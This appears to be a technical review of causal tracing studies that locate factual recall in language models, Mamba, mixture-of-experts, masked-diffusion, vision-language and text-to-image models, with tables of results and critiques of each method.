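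Schut and colleagues suggest that the model identifies the country at the middle-layer site and recalls its capital later. That reverses part of the original hypothesis, in which the early site already supplies properties of the subject. Their traces don't show which account is right, because they restored only whole hidden states. They also did not separate MLPs from attention, so the result adds no evidence about the role of MLPs. All the prompts test one relation, and many country names are single tokens, so restoring the only noisy token in the early layers is bound to help. The result does extend the broad pattern to a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024.

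### Other models from 2024 and 2025

Friedman and Song also reproduced the averaged heatmaps on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Their two severed curves were furthest apart at layers 3 to 10, which are 12% to 40% of the way through the model. The result agrees with the one from GPT-2 XL about which module matters, and the range includes the depth of the GPT-2 XL peak.

*The Quantum Sieve Tracer* (2026) gives layer 9 of 16 for Llama-3.2-1B and layer 7 of 28 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. These numbers are hard to use because the paper treats the steepest rise in recovery and its peak as the same thing, although they can be many layers apart, and because the trace does not separate MLPs from attention.

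Hochman and colleagues measured the depth of recall without adding noise. They copied the subject's state at one layer into every later layer at the same tokens, which stopped any further processing there, and found the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. Averaged over 2,000 facts per model, this layer was 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or even 20.

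These depths are earlier than the peak in GPT-2 XL, but they measure something different. A model might need no more processing at the subject, even if the subject's state does not yet contain the answer, because later tokens can do the remaining processing. The frozen state was also often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues gave all the earlier layers a swapped subject and supplied the correct state only from that point on, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.1%. Later tokens must therefore often use information they get from the subject in lower layers, which tracing one hidden state at a time can miss.

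### The traces side by side

Each fraction in the table is a layer's number divided by the last layer's number, counting from 0. Many of the studies show the peak only in a heatmap and describe its position in words. The last column refers to the subject tokens.

| Source | Model | Noise | Window | Peak as a fraction of depth | Leading module |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 3 standard deviations | 10 layers | 0.36 | MLP |
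| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | 0.025, 0.03 | 10 layers | Early layers | MLP, with early attention |
| Choe and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 3 standard deviations | Not stated | Early layers | MLP |
| Choe and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 standard deviations | Not stated | About 0.15 (attention) | Attention when restored or zeroed, MLP when severed |
| Park and Jo | LLaMA-3-8B | 3 standard deviations | 10 layers | Early to middle layers | MLP |
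| Park and Jo | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 standard deviations | 10 layers | Early to middle layers | MLP, with early attention |
| Fierro and colleagues | EuroLLM-9B | 3 standard deviations | 5 layers | Early layers | MLP |
| Fierro and colleagues | XGLM-7.5B | 3 standard deviations | 4 layers | No early site | None |
| Schut and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B, Aya-23-35B | Enough to push the answer below a set probability | Single hidden states | Middle layers | Not separated |
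| Friedman and Song | Gemma-2-2B | Gaussian, scale not given | Single hidden states, modules severed | 0.12 to 0.40 (largest gap) | MLP |
| Hochman and colleagues | LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | None | State copied to all later layers | 0.15, 0.23 (processing complete) | Not separated |

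## What happens in state-space, mixture-of-experts and masked-diffusion language models?

The early site at the last subject token also appears in Mamba, a state-space model without attention or MLP modules. It appears in masked-diffusion models too, which do not process text from left to right, but it is weaker and more spread out there. For mixture-of-experts models, Lu and colleagues traced only the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site.

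### Mamba has one kind of block

A transformer looks back at earlier tokens through attention. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, instead compresses what it has read into a memory of fixed size and updates that memory at every token:

$$x(t+1) = A(t)\,x(t) + B(t)\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C(t)\,x(t).$$

Here $u(t)$ is the input from token $t$, $x$ is the memory, and $y$ is the output. $A$ controls how much of the old memory the layer keeps, $B$ controls what the new token adds, and $C$ controls what the layer reads out. All three can depend on the current token.

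Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, adapted causal tracing to the 2.8-billion-parameter version, which has 64 identical blocks. Each block adds one vector to the hidden state:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + o_i^{(l)}, \qquad o_i^{(l)} = W_o^{(l)}\big(s_i^{(l)} \otimes g_i^{(l)}\big),$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $s$ comes from a short convolution over four neighbouring tokens followed by the memory update, so it brings in information from earlier tokens, as attention does. The gate $g$ depends only on the token's own hidden state, as an MLP output does once attention has done its part. The hidden state is still a running sum, so restoring it needs no changes. The difference is that a transformer adds its attention and MLP outputs, while Mamba multiplies $s$ and $g$.

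Sen Sharma and colleagues corrupted the prompts by subject swapping, for example with Pelé in place of Michael Jordan. They traced 400 facts from six relations, restored ten layers at a time for $s$, $g$ and $o$, and reported normalized effects:

| Restored | Closest counterpart in a transformer | Early site | Late site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state $h$ | Hidden state | Strong | Strong |
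| Block output $o$ | Attention and MLP outputs together | Strong | Strong |
| Memory path $s$ | Attention output | Little effect | Strong |
| Gate $g$ | MLP output, loosely | Weak | Weaker |

The locations match those in GPT-2 XL, and $s$ behaves much like attention. But no component has a strong effect only at the early site, whereas MLP outputs do in Pythia-2.8b, the comparison transformer.

In GPT-2 XL, swapping the subject left hardly any peak in the middle MLP layers, whereas in Pythia the MLP outputs still had clear effects at the early site. The weak peak under swapping may therefore be partly specific to GPT-2. The ten-layer window may also have strengthened Pythia's effects, since it covers 31% of Pythia's 32 layers but only 16% of Mamba's 64. That difference also makes it harder to compare the strength of Mamba's gate with that of Pythia's MLPs.

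The strongest restoration effect shifts from the last subject token to the last prompt token more abruptly in Mamba than in Pythia. Restoring the hidden state at the last subject token has a strong effect up to about layer 46. After that, it has almost no effect, and restoring the state at the last prompt token recovers the full clean probability.

### Severing paths that multiply each other

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested which path the early site depends on by restoring a hidden state while holding that token's $s$, $g$ or $o$ at its corrupted values. The restored state could still affect later tokens through their own memory updates.

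Because the block multiplies $s$ and $g$, the cuts overlap. Let $s_*$ and $g_*$ be the corrupted values, and $\Delta s$ and $\Delta g$ the changes that the restored state causes. The product then changes by

$$(s_*+\Delta s)\otimes(g_*+\Delta g) - s_*\otimes g_* = \Delta s\otimes g_* + s_*\otimes\Delta g + \Delta s\otimes\Delta g.$$

Severing $s$ removes the first and third terms, severing $g$ removes the second and third, and severing $o$ removes all three. The drops from severing $s$ and $g$ both include the third term, so they are not separate shares of the effect.

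At the last subject token, every cut substantially reduced the effect of states restored before about layer 27. Severing $o$ reduced it most, followed by $g$ and then $s$. The large effect of severing $o$ is unsurprising, since that cut stops all further processing at the token. The order of the other two loosely resembles the transformer result, in which MLPs mattered more than attention. But severing $s$ also had a clear effect, unlike severing attention in GPT-2 XL. One likely reason is that the token's own state also passes through $s$, so freezing $s$ blocks more than information from earlier tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the roles of components are less clearly separated in Mamba than in transformers.

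They also subtracted the effects of restoring $s$ and $g$ separately from the effect of restoring $o$, which left a clear remainder at the early site but not at the late site. They attribute this remainder to the matrix $W_o$. But $W_o$ acts on all three terms, and only $\Delta s\otimes\Delta g$ is missing when each path is restored alone. The remainder therefore seems to be better evidence that the early site depends on both paths together than that $W_o$ holds the facts.

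### Later work on Mamba and on hybrids

Another way to trace a fact is to block information from passing between two tokens. This is harder in Mamba than in a transformer because Mamba's convolution mixes each token into the next three. When Sen Sharma and colleagues removed one token's direct contribution to another, the model could often still use the first token's information. They therefore replaced that token's input to the memory path with an average, which hides the token from all later ones.

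On 700 facts, hiding the subject did the most damage in the early layers, where the model presumably puts the name together, and in layers 43 to 48, close to the handover found by tracing. Hiding only the last subject token did the most damage around layers 20 and 21. The paper takes this as a sign that the model relies on the whole name being available at that token by that depth.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to cutting single connections. A Mamba layer can be rewritten as a table of weights between pairs of tokens, much like attention, so they set chosen weights to zero. They tested 672 facts that all their models answered correctly, cutting connections in nine adjacent layers at a time. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2, cutting the connection from the subject to the last prompt token lowered the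 probability of the correct answer most when the cut was made somewhat past the middle layers. Information that still leaks through the convolution may make these drops too small, but it would not create them.

GPT-2 depended on the flow of information from the relation words to the last token mainly in its early layers, and the Mamba models mainly in later ones. Strangely, when Endy and colleagues blocked the flow from the last token to itself in the final layers of Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1 regardless of its original value, which they don't explain.

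These experiments support a late transfer from the subject to the end of the prompt, but they do not retest the early site. The direct evidence for that site in Mamba is still the 2024 trace of one model.

Many newer models are hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers like Mamba's. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the two components separately in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let each model read a context, then kept either the attention cache or the recurrent memory and discarded the other. With only the cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items from the context. With only the recurrent memory, the models found none of the items. When instructed to answer in a certain language, the models had about 1% accuracy with only the cache, but kept 70% to 80%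 of their normal accuracy with only the recurrent memory.

Afendulev and colleagues also paired the cache from one context with the memory from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer's content came from the context that supplied the cache, and its language came from the context that supplied the memory. This tested reading from context, so it doesn't show how hybrids recall facts learned in training. But it suggests that a causal trace of a hybrid should restore the two kinds of layer separately, because they may carry different parts of the answer.

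### From layers to single experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{e \in S(x)} w_e(x)\,E_e(x),$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of chosen experts and $w_e$ the weight of expert $e$. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base chooses 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, and Mixtral-8x7B chooses 2 of 8 in each of its 32.

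In a mixture-of-experts model, restoring the sum of the expert outputs is the same as restoring an MLP output. Restoring one expert is harder because noise can change which experts the router selects. At the Mixtral layer that Lu and colleagues studied, corruption changed at least one of the selected experts in 70 of 128 test cases.

They dealt with this by fixing the choices made in each run. Let $c_e$ be what expert $e$ contributes to the sum, or zero if the router did not choose it. They then added

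$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{corrupted})$$

to the corrupted layer output. For an expert chosen only in the corrupted run, this takes away its contribution. The patch does not show what would happen if the model could choose a replacement.

Lu and colleagues corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise at three standard deviations and measured recovery by logit difference. They used 256 facts per model, half to choose a layer and an expert that the router picked often, and the other half to test the choice, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the results. The test half gave these figures:

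| | Qwen3 | Mixtral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Recovery from the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Recovery from the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Expert's recovery as a share of the layer's | 51% | 22% |
| Equal share among the chosen experts | 12.5% | 50% |
| Chosen expert minus other active experts | +0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 stands out. Its recovery was 0.459 higher than that of an active expert with similar router weight, but only 0.188 higher after Lu and colleagues scaled the two patches to equal length, so part of its lead comes from the length of its output vector. Its effect also depends on the fact, since inserting the expert's patch from a different fact gave an average recovery of −0.032.

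Even so, the expert's role is limited. It had the largest effect of all active experts in 53 of the 115 cases where experts could be ranked, and restoring it never made the correct object the model's top prediction. Restoring the whole of layer 44 recovers only about 16% of the logit difference lost to noise, so most of the recall must depend on something outside that layer.

In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than its partner on average, and only the pair stood out from the alternatives. Restoring the two experts from the clean run recovered 0.303 more than restoring random pairs from the same layer. Random pairs are a weak baseline because they often include experts that neither run used, whose patches are zero. A better comparison is with other pairs drawn from the experts active in either run, and the clean pair still recovered 0.176 more than these on the 70 facts where they existed.

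Lu and colleagues suggest that having 128 experts lets each one specialize more narrowly. But the two models also differ in their training data, tokenizers and the facts that passed the filters, so the cause cannot be determined from this comparison. The study also doesn't compare experts with attention outputs, which dominate the late site in GPT-2 XL. Finding an early site in these models would require the same patches at the last subject token.

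### Masked-diffusion models read the whole prompt at once

A masked-diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. To generate an answer, it starts with a row of mask tokens and replaces them over several steps. Its attention works in both directions, so in "The Space Needle is in downtown", the state at "Space" can draw on "Needle" and "downtown" from the first layer.

Park and Jo traced two masked-diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They appended eight mask tokens to each prompt and measured the object's probability at the first mask. They used a single pass through the model because the usual stepwise generation would mix the contributions of different layers across steps. They corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise, as they did in their left-to-right baseline models.

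Both models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP modules of the early to middle layers, and a late site at the answer position, where attention dominated. Two other methods, zeroing ten adjacent MLP outputs and multiplying MLP outputs by their gradients, ranked the layers at the last subject token in nearly the same order as causal tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98.

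The early peaks were much lower than in the left-to-right models. Confidence could have explained this, because facts that a model predicts with high probability tend to give stronger peaks. Park and Jo therefore compared facts with similar clean probabilities. These are some of the peak normalized effects:

| Clean probability | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
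| 10–20% | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 40–50% | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
| 70–80% | 68% | 20% | 74% | 46% |
| 90–100% | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The masked-diffusion model had a lower peak than the autoregressive model in all nine probability ranges. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% of LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen's. Differences in confidence are therefore not the main reason for the gap.

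Park and Jo conclude that recall in masked-diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. But the experiment itself may account for some of the difference. When an experimenter restores the last subject token in a left-to-right model, only noisy tokens before it can damage it again. In LLaDA, tokens after the subject can also damage it, because they have already attended to the noisy subject. Restoring a single state may therefore recover less, even if the model normally recalls the fact in one place.

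Guo and colleagues, who masked the subject instead of noising it, also looked into the strong effect of layer-0 attention in LLaDA. To find out what that attention contributes, they let the subject tokens attend to one group of tokens at a time:

| What the subject tokens could attend to | Share of the layer-0 attention effect |
| --- | --- |
| Relation words only | 84% |
| Other words of the subject only | 21% |
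| Themselves only | 3% |
| Mask tokens only | 0% |

They conclude that layer 0 merges the relation's wording into the subject's state, and that MLPs 1 to 8 use the combined state to look up the fact. The percentages are puzzling as evidence for this, because the relation words are also visible in the corrupted run, and their embeddings at layer 0 contain nothing about the subject. The restored output can reflect the subject's identity only through how strongly the subject attends to each relation word. Some of the recovery may come from a better guess at the type of answer.

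A separate experiment by Guo and colleagues supports the merging claim more firmly. They used the states at subject positions to search for matching facts. When they removed the messages from the relation words, the search still found the right subject but picked the relation at chance level. Inserting messages from a different relation steered the search towards that relation.

### Does reading order create the early site?

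Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that Mamba and transformers share the early site, despite their different components, because both read from beginning to end. On this view, the last token of a name is the first point at which recognizing the subject is both possible and useful.

Tracing Mamba cannot test this explanation, because Mamba processes text left to right, as autoregressive transformers do. Masked-diffusion models provide a better test because every token of a name can attend to the whole name from the start, so the model has no obvious need to gather the name's information at the last token. If left-to-right processing is necessary for the last subject token to stand out, that token should not stand out in these models.

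LLaDA is the most important case because its developers trained it from scratch as a masked-diffusion model, whereas Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the site from it. The last subject token still stands out in LLaDA, which is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. Reading order may still make the site more concentrated, which would be consistent with the low peaks. But LLaDA's training also differs from LLaMA's, and noise spreading in both directions could lower the peaks too.

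Park and Jo traced three more masked-diffusion models, all derived from earlier models, so they add less independent evidence than three models trained from scratch would. LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA, and DiffuLLaMA was converted from LLaMA-2. Both had their strongest MLP effect at the last subject token. DiffuGPT-m, a 355-million-parameter model converted from GPT-2 Medium, had its strongest effect at the first subject token. GPT-2 Medium peaked at the last subject token, so the peak seems to have moved during conversion. This might be expected if left-to-right processing had helped keep the peak at the last token, but the evidence comes from a single small model.

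Masked-diffusion and left-to-right models may recall a fact at the same location without performing the same computation there. Guo and colleagues found that the subject's state in LLaDA depends on the words after it, which is impossible in a left-to-right model. When they reversed the task by hiding the subject and leaving the object visible, the early site formed at the object. They averaged over all the tokens in a name, so their results do not show whether the last token played a special role.

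A model trained to read from right to left would test the reading-order hypothesis more directly. It would finish reading a name at the name's first token, so if the hypothesis is correct, an early site should appear there.

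## What does the method find in models that handle images?

Image models have no shared site like the early site in language models. In models that answer questions about pictures, the strongest effects can appear anywhere from the first layers to the last, depending on whether the experimenter corrupts the picture or the question, and whether the corruption is noise or a swap. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from captions, tracing found one clear site at the last subject token, but two newer picture generators lack this site.

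### Noise on the picture in BLIP

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP, a question-answering model with three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into 577 vectors, called patch embeddings, nearly all of which represent one small square of the picture. A 12-layer question encoder processes the question, and its text tokens draw on the image vectors through cross-attention. A 12-layer decoder then writes the answer.

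They used questions about colour, such as "What is the color of the animal?", because BLIP answered 80% of these correctly, compared with 26% of questions about location and 3% about counting. They corrupted each image by multiplying its patch embeddings by noise instead of adding noise to them. They drew one noise sample $\epsilon$ per image from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\nu = 5$, and applied it to every patch.

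If the sample contains an independent factor for each number in an embedding $e$, multiplying is the same as adding noise in proportion to each number's size:

$$e \odot \epsilon = e + e \odot (\epsilon - 1), \qquad \cos(e,\; e \odot \epsilon) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu^2}}.$$

The cosine is then 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the usual noise in language models. If the sample is a single number, it only stretches, shrinks or reverses the embedding. The published description fits either reading.

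Palit and colleagues restored one hidden state at a time, in the question encoder or the decoder, and averaged the normalized effect over 200 questions with ten noise draws each. In the question encoder, only the last layer had much effect, and it did so at every question token. In the decoder, the effect was mostly in the last three layers. There was no sign of an early site.

They suggest that the picture may not matter to BLIP's computation until the end, or that the final layers may override whatever comes before. BLIP's design makes the second explanation likely. The question encoder reads the picture again in each layer, so after a state is restored at layer 3, the corrupted picture can still affect the computation in eight more layers. In GPT-2 XL, the noise enters only at the input, although it can still spread from the noised tokens. Restoring the decoder's final state at the position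 where it predicts the answer must also recover the prediction, because the prediction is computed from that state. The late site in a language model must appear for the same reason. These traces are therefore poor evidence about where BLIP uses the picture.

They also varied the noise level from 0.1 to 30. The normalized effect, averaged over all layers and tokens, fell as the noise grew and was sometimes negative. They chose a level of 5 as a compromise between noise too weak to test anything and noise too strong for any single restoration to undo.

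### Corrupting the question instead of the picture

LLaVA converts a picture into 576 tokens and feeds them to an ordinary language model along with the words of the question. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) applies causal tracing to factual questions in LLaVA-7B and in a version of Microsoft's Phi-2 that takes 729 image tokens.

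The first attempt used the standard method, adding noise to all the image tokens and to the words that refer to the picture, such as "this building". Restoring module outputs recovered nothing, even when ten layers were restored at a time. A likely reason is that so many tokens were damaged. A subject's name usually has fewer than five tokens, so restoring one repairs a good part of the damage, but restoring one position in LLaVA leaves at least 575 noisy image tokens for the later layers to attend to.

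Basu and colleagues therefore left the picture intact and changed the words that refer to it. For a picture of the Space Needle, they replaced "this building" in "Which city is this building located in?" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the picture. They then restored MLP or attention outputs at each token and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" rose. For comparison, they ran the same method on LLaMA-7B (the Vicuna version), the kind of language model inside LLaVA, using text questions that name the subject.

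| Model | Words changed | Layers with strong MLP effects | Smallest window that showed an effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-7B | Words referring to the picture | 1 to 4 | 1 layer |
| LLaMA-7B | Name of the subject | 4 to 7 | 5 layers |
| LLaVA-7B | A further condition in the text, such as a year | Early and middle | 6 layers |

Early self-attention layers also had an effect in LLaVA, though a weaker one when they were restored one at a time. The Phi-2 model gave similar results. Basu and colleagues conclude that models with image input retrieve information from earlier layers than text-only models do, and draw on less of their stored memory.

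The difference in depth is small. Both ranges lie in the first quarter of a 32-layer model, about three layers apart. That gap is narrower than the five-layer window needed for LLaMA, so the window could account for some of the shift.

It is also unclear whether the restored outputs contain the fact. The corrupted run still includes the picture of the Space Needle, so to answer "Seattle" again, the model only has to recover that the question is about the building in the picture. The clean MLP outputs at "building" in the first few layers may supply that information, and the later layers can then identify the landmark and recall its city. Restoring a single layer would be enough to supply it, which would explain the small window without any difference in how much memory the model uses.

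*Too Late to Recall* (2025) supports this interpretation. It finds that LLaVA-style models recall facts about things in pictures less well than their underlying language models recall facts about the same things by name. It attributes this gap to the models recognizing what is in the picture only after the early MLP layers that would normally look up facts about it. Inserting the early MLP outputs that the language model uses for recall closed 35% of the accuracy gap on average, compared with 16% for random patching. If recognition comes this late, the MLP modules in layers 1 to 4 are probably not retrieving facts about the building.

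The delay may depend on training. In the same study, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had far more training on images, seemed to use the same recall mechanism for a picture as for a name.

### Swapping one picture for another

In text, researchers can swap a name for another of equal token length, but pictures have no obvious equivalent, which is one reason early studies used noise. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, solved this by finding pairs of real pictures that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat each lying on grass, or a happy face and an angry one. The model then chooses between two answers given in the question, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

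To corrupt the text instead, they kept the picture and replaced both answer options with wrong ones of the same token length. In BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, they restored the output of one module at one token at a time and measured how much the correct answer's probability rose. For BLIP, they used 500 correctly answered questions per task, with the correct option first in half of them.

Swapping the picture gave strong MLP effects in the middle layers, while swapping the words gave them in the early to middle layers. Gaussian noise on the picture gave a strong MLP effect only in the last layer, close to Palit and colleagues' result. The difference between swapping pictures and words makes sense because a text token contains its own word from the start but gains information about the picture as it passes through the layers. This difference may also help explain why Basu and colleagues, who changed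 only words, found such early effects in LLaVA.

In BLIP, the middle layers showed an effect with swapping but not with noise, the reverse of the GPT-2 XL result. So noise doesn't always exaggerate the effect of the middle layers. Its influence depends on what it damages and how often the model reads the damaged input.

Golovanevsky and colleagues consider swapping more reliable than noise, partly because it highlights the middle layers that earlier language studies had found important. This argument is somewhat circular, because their result then cannot independently confirm the language finding. Many of their image pairs are also separate photographs that differ in background as well as in the animal shown. To check whether this mattered, they used an image generator to repaint only part of a picture, for example turning the sand under a seated man into a chair. The traces looked much the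 same, although the generator sometimes added visible errors.

They then tested individual attention heads, measuring the change in logit difference, and looked for heads with unusually large effects in every task. BLIP had three such cross-attention heads:

- Head 0 in layer 3 links a word to the matching part of the picture. It was the only one that mattered whether the picture or the words were wrong.
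- Head 3 in layer 5 mostly attends away from the object that the word names.
- Head 11 in layer 0 reduces attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive a great deal of it.

These heads are all in the first half of the network, which is further evidence that BLIP uses the picture well before its final layers.

In LLaVA, restoring an attention head at the correct answer's token changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average, while restoring one at "Assistant:", the marker at the end of the prompt, changed it by up to 0.4. The larger effect at the end of the prompt resembles the late site in language models.

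An experimenter can also keep the picture the same and change the instruction. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures that contradict general knowledge, such as a blue strawberry. One prompt leads the model to answer from the picture, and another leads it to answer from general knowledge. Copying a component's activation from one run to the other shows whether that component can change the top answer from red to blue or back. Both runs use ordinary inputs, so this avoids the objection to noise, but it tests what determines which source the model uses, not where the model recalls a fact.

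### Image tokens do not map neatly onto the picture

Causal tracing of models that combine text with other media was still relatively limited in early 2025, according to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025). Several studies since then have returned to adding noise, but in different places. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds it to the picture before the image encoder processes it. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds noise of three standard deviations to all the image tokens, which reduces accuracy to chance, and measures recovery in logit difference.

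The second method needs a separate version for each architecture. LLaVA and Qwen3-VL place image tokens in the text sequence, while Llama-3.2-Vision processes images through dedicated cross-attention layers. Adding noise at the input of one model can therefore disrupt a different stage of the computation than adding it at the cross-attention layers of another.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that the patching technique that works for facts in text fails in models with image input because visual information is spread over the whole sequence. The last token of a name can gather the whole name, but no single token does this for a picture. The study tests nine models on 100 examples each, in which the picture conflicts with what the model would otherwise say. It replaces the states of all tokens at one layer, then those of the text tokens or image tokens alone.

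Replacing every token's hidden state at one layer must produce the other run's answer, because the later layers then receive the same input as in that run. Replacing only some of the tokens is more informative. Replacing only the text tokens changed the answer in 0% to 2% of cases. Replacing only the image tokens kept 97% to 101% of the full effect in the LLaVA family and DeepSeek-Janus, but only 70% in Qwen2-VL, where some visual information had apparently already moved to the text tokens.

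In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found that image tokens with large causal effects often lie outside the region the question asks about, across several models and kinds of corruption. Basu and colleagues had found something similar in LLaVA using a measure of attention. In the first layer, the word referring to the picture drew most strongly on roughly the last 36 of the 576 image tokens. LLaVA arranges its image tokens row by row in a 24-by-24 grid, so these 36 cover the bottom row and a half, which seldom contains the building or person in question.

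Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens may summarize the picture. The image encoder could have produced the summary, since patches exchange information there before reaching the language model. The language model might also attend to these tokens because they are close to the question. Either way, a heatmap laid over the picture can show which vectors affect the answer without showing which part of the scene they describe.

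Other methods locate the transfer of information from image to text in the lower to middle layers. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) blocks attention between groups of tokens and finds two stages in these layers, a general transfer of visual information followed by a more targeted one. Blocking and restoring may not identify the same layer, so *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separately measures how long the model needs attention to the image tokens, how long it needs their states, and how long restoring those states can still repair a wrong answer.

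### How Stable Diffusion draws a picture

Models such as Stable Diffusion turn a caption into a picture in many small steps, starting from random noise. During training, the model sees real pictures mixed with noise,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\alpha_t$ sets the proportions. A denoising network learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from the mixture and the caption. To draw a new picture, the model repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. Stable Diffusion does this with a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end.

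The caption first passes through a separate text encoder, which outputs a vector for each token. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions. This encoder has 12 blocks, each with an attention module and an MLP module, and like GPT-2 it processes text from left to right.

The denoising network is a UNet, which shrinks the picture through one series of layers and enlarges it again through another. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) traces a UNet with 70 layers. Some are cross-attention layers, which let each part of the picture draw on the caption's vectors. The others are self-attention, feed-forward and ResNet layers. The ResNet layers process neighbouring parts of the picture together.

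### Tracing a caption

Suppose the caption is "A house in the style of Van Gogh". Basu and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Draw a picture from the intact caption and save the layers' outputs.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "Van Gogh" and draw another picture.
3. Keep the noise, but overwrite one layer's output with its clean value. In the UNet, do this at every denoising step. In the text encoder, do it at one token, once, because the caption's vectors stay the same throughout.
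4. Measure how well the restored picture matches the caption, and repeat for the other layers.

There is no correct next token whose probability could serve as the outcome. They use CLIP-Score instead, which measures the similarity between CLIP's vector for the picture and its vector for the caption. With $S$ for this score, $x_{\text{res}}$ and $x_{\text{corr}}$ for the restored and corrupted pictures, and $c$ for the caption, they define the effect as

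$$\mathrm{AIE} = \big|S(x_{\text{res}}, c) - S(x_{\text{corr}}, c)\big|.$$

With the absolute value, making the picture worse counts as much as making it better. In practice they avoid this by using only the restored picture's score, since the corrupted picture is the same for every layer.

To set a threshold for calling a layer causal, Basu and colleagues had people judge the restored pictures for ten captions per attribute and mark the layers that brought back a faithful picture. The threshold was the lowest average score among the layers marked for all ten captions. They applied it to the full set of 1,344 captions about objects, artistic styles, colours and actions. They left viewpoint and number out of the main analysis because the model often got these wrong even with an intact caption.

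### One site in the text encoder, many in the UNet

In the text encoder, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token passed the threshold. This was true for all four attributes, and also in a later version of Stable Diffusion with a larger CLIP encoder.

Layers in many parts of the UNet passed the threshold, and they were densest in the part that enlarges the picture. Which layers passed depended on the attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back the style but not the object, colour or action, while restoring a cross-attention layer in the middle brought back only the action. Most of the effective layers were self-attention or ResNet layers, which surprised Basu and colleagues because the caption enters the UNet through cross-attention.

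Causal tracing finds a single site in CLIP's text encoder, in contrast to the middle MLP site in language models. The missing MLP peak in CLIP is not evidence of a real difference, because the experiments restored only one layer at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP peak appeared only when wider windows of layers were restored.

The first attention layer may only supply the subject word again, as early attention may do in Qwen. Many of the subjects, such as "dog" or "red", are probably single tokens. The method may then have found where the model receives the subject's identity, without finding where it stores knowledge about the subject.

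The UNet results are harder to interpret because the network receives the half-finished picture at every step. In the clean run, that picture begins to look like a Van Gogh long before the last step, so the saved outputs contain parts of the painting. Copying them into the corrupted run at each step can rebuild the painting even if the restored layer contributes no knowledge of the style.

An additional test by Basu and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced the entire caption with noise in all the cross-attention layers after the restored layer, and restoring a single ResNet layer still brought back the right object. They describe such activations as signatures of visual attributes and conclude that these activations can bypass the caption completely. Such a layer may be passing on a partial picture rather than looking up what a dog looks like.

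### Newer generators without a clear site

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the traces on several other generators:

| Model | Text encoder | Single site in the text encoder? | Causal layers in the UNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One CLIP encoder | Yes | Densely spread |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One larger CLIP encoder | Yes | Densely spread |
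| SD-XL | Two CLIP encoders | No | About 5% of layers, spread out |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | No | No strong ones |

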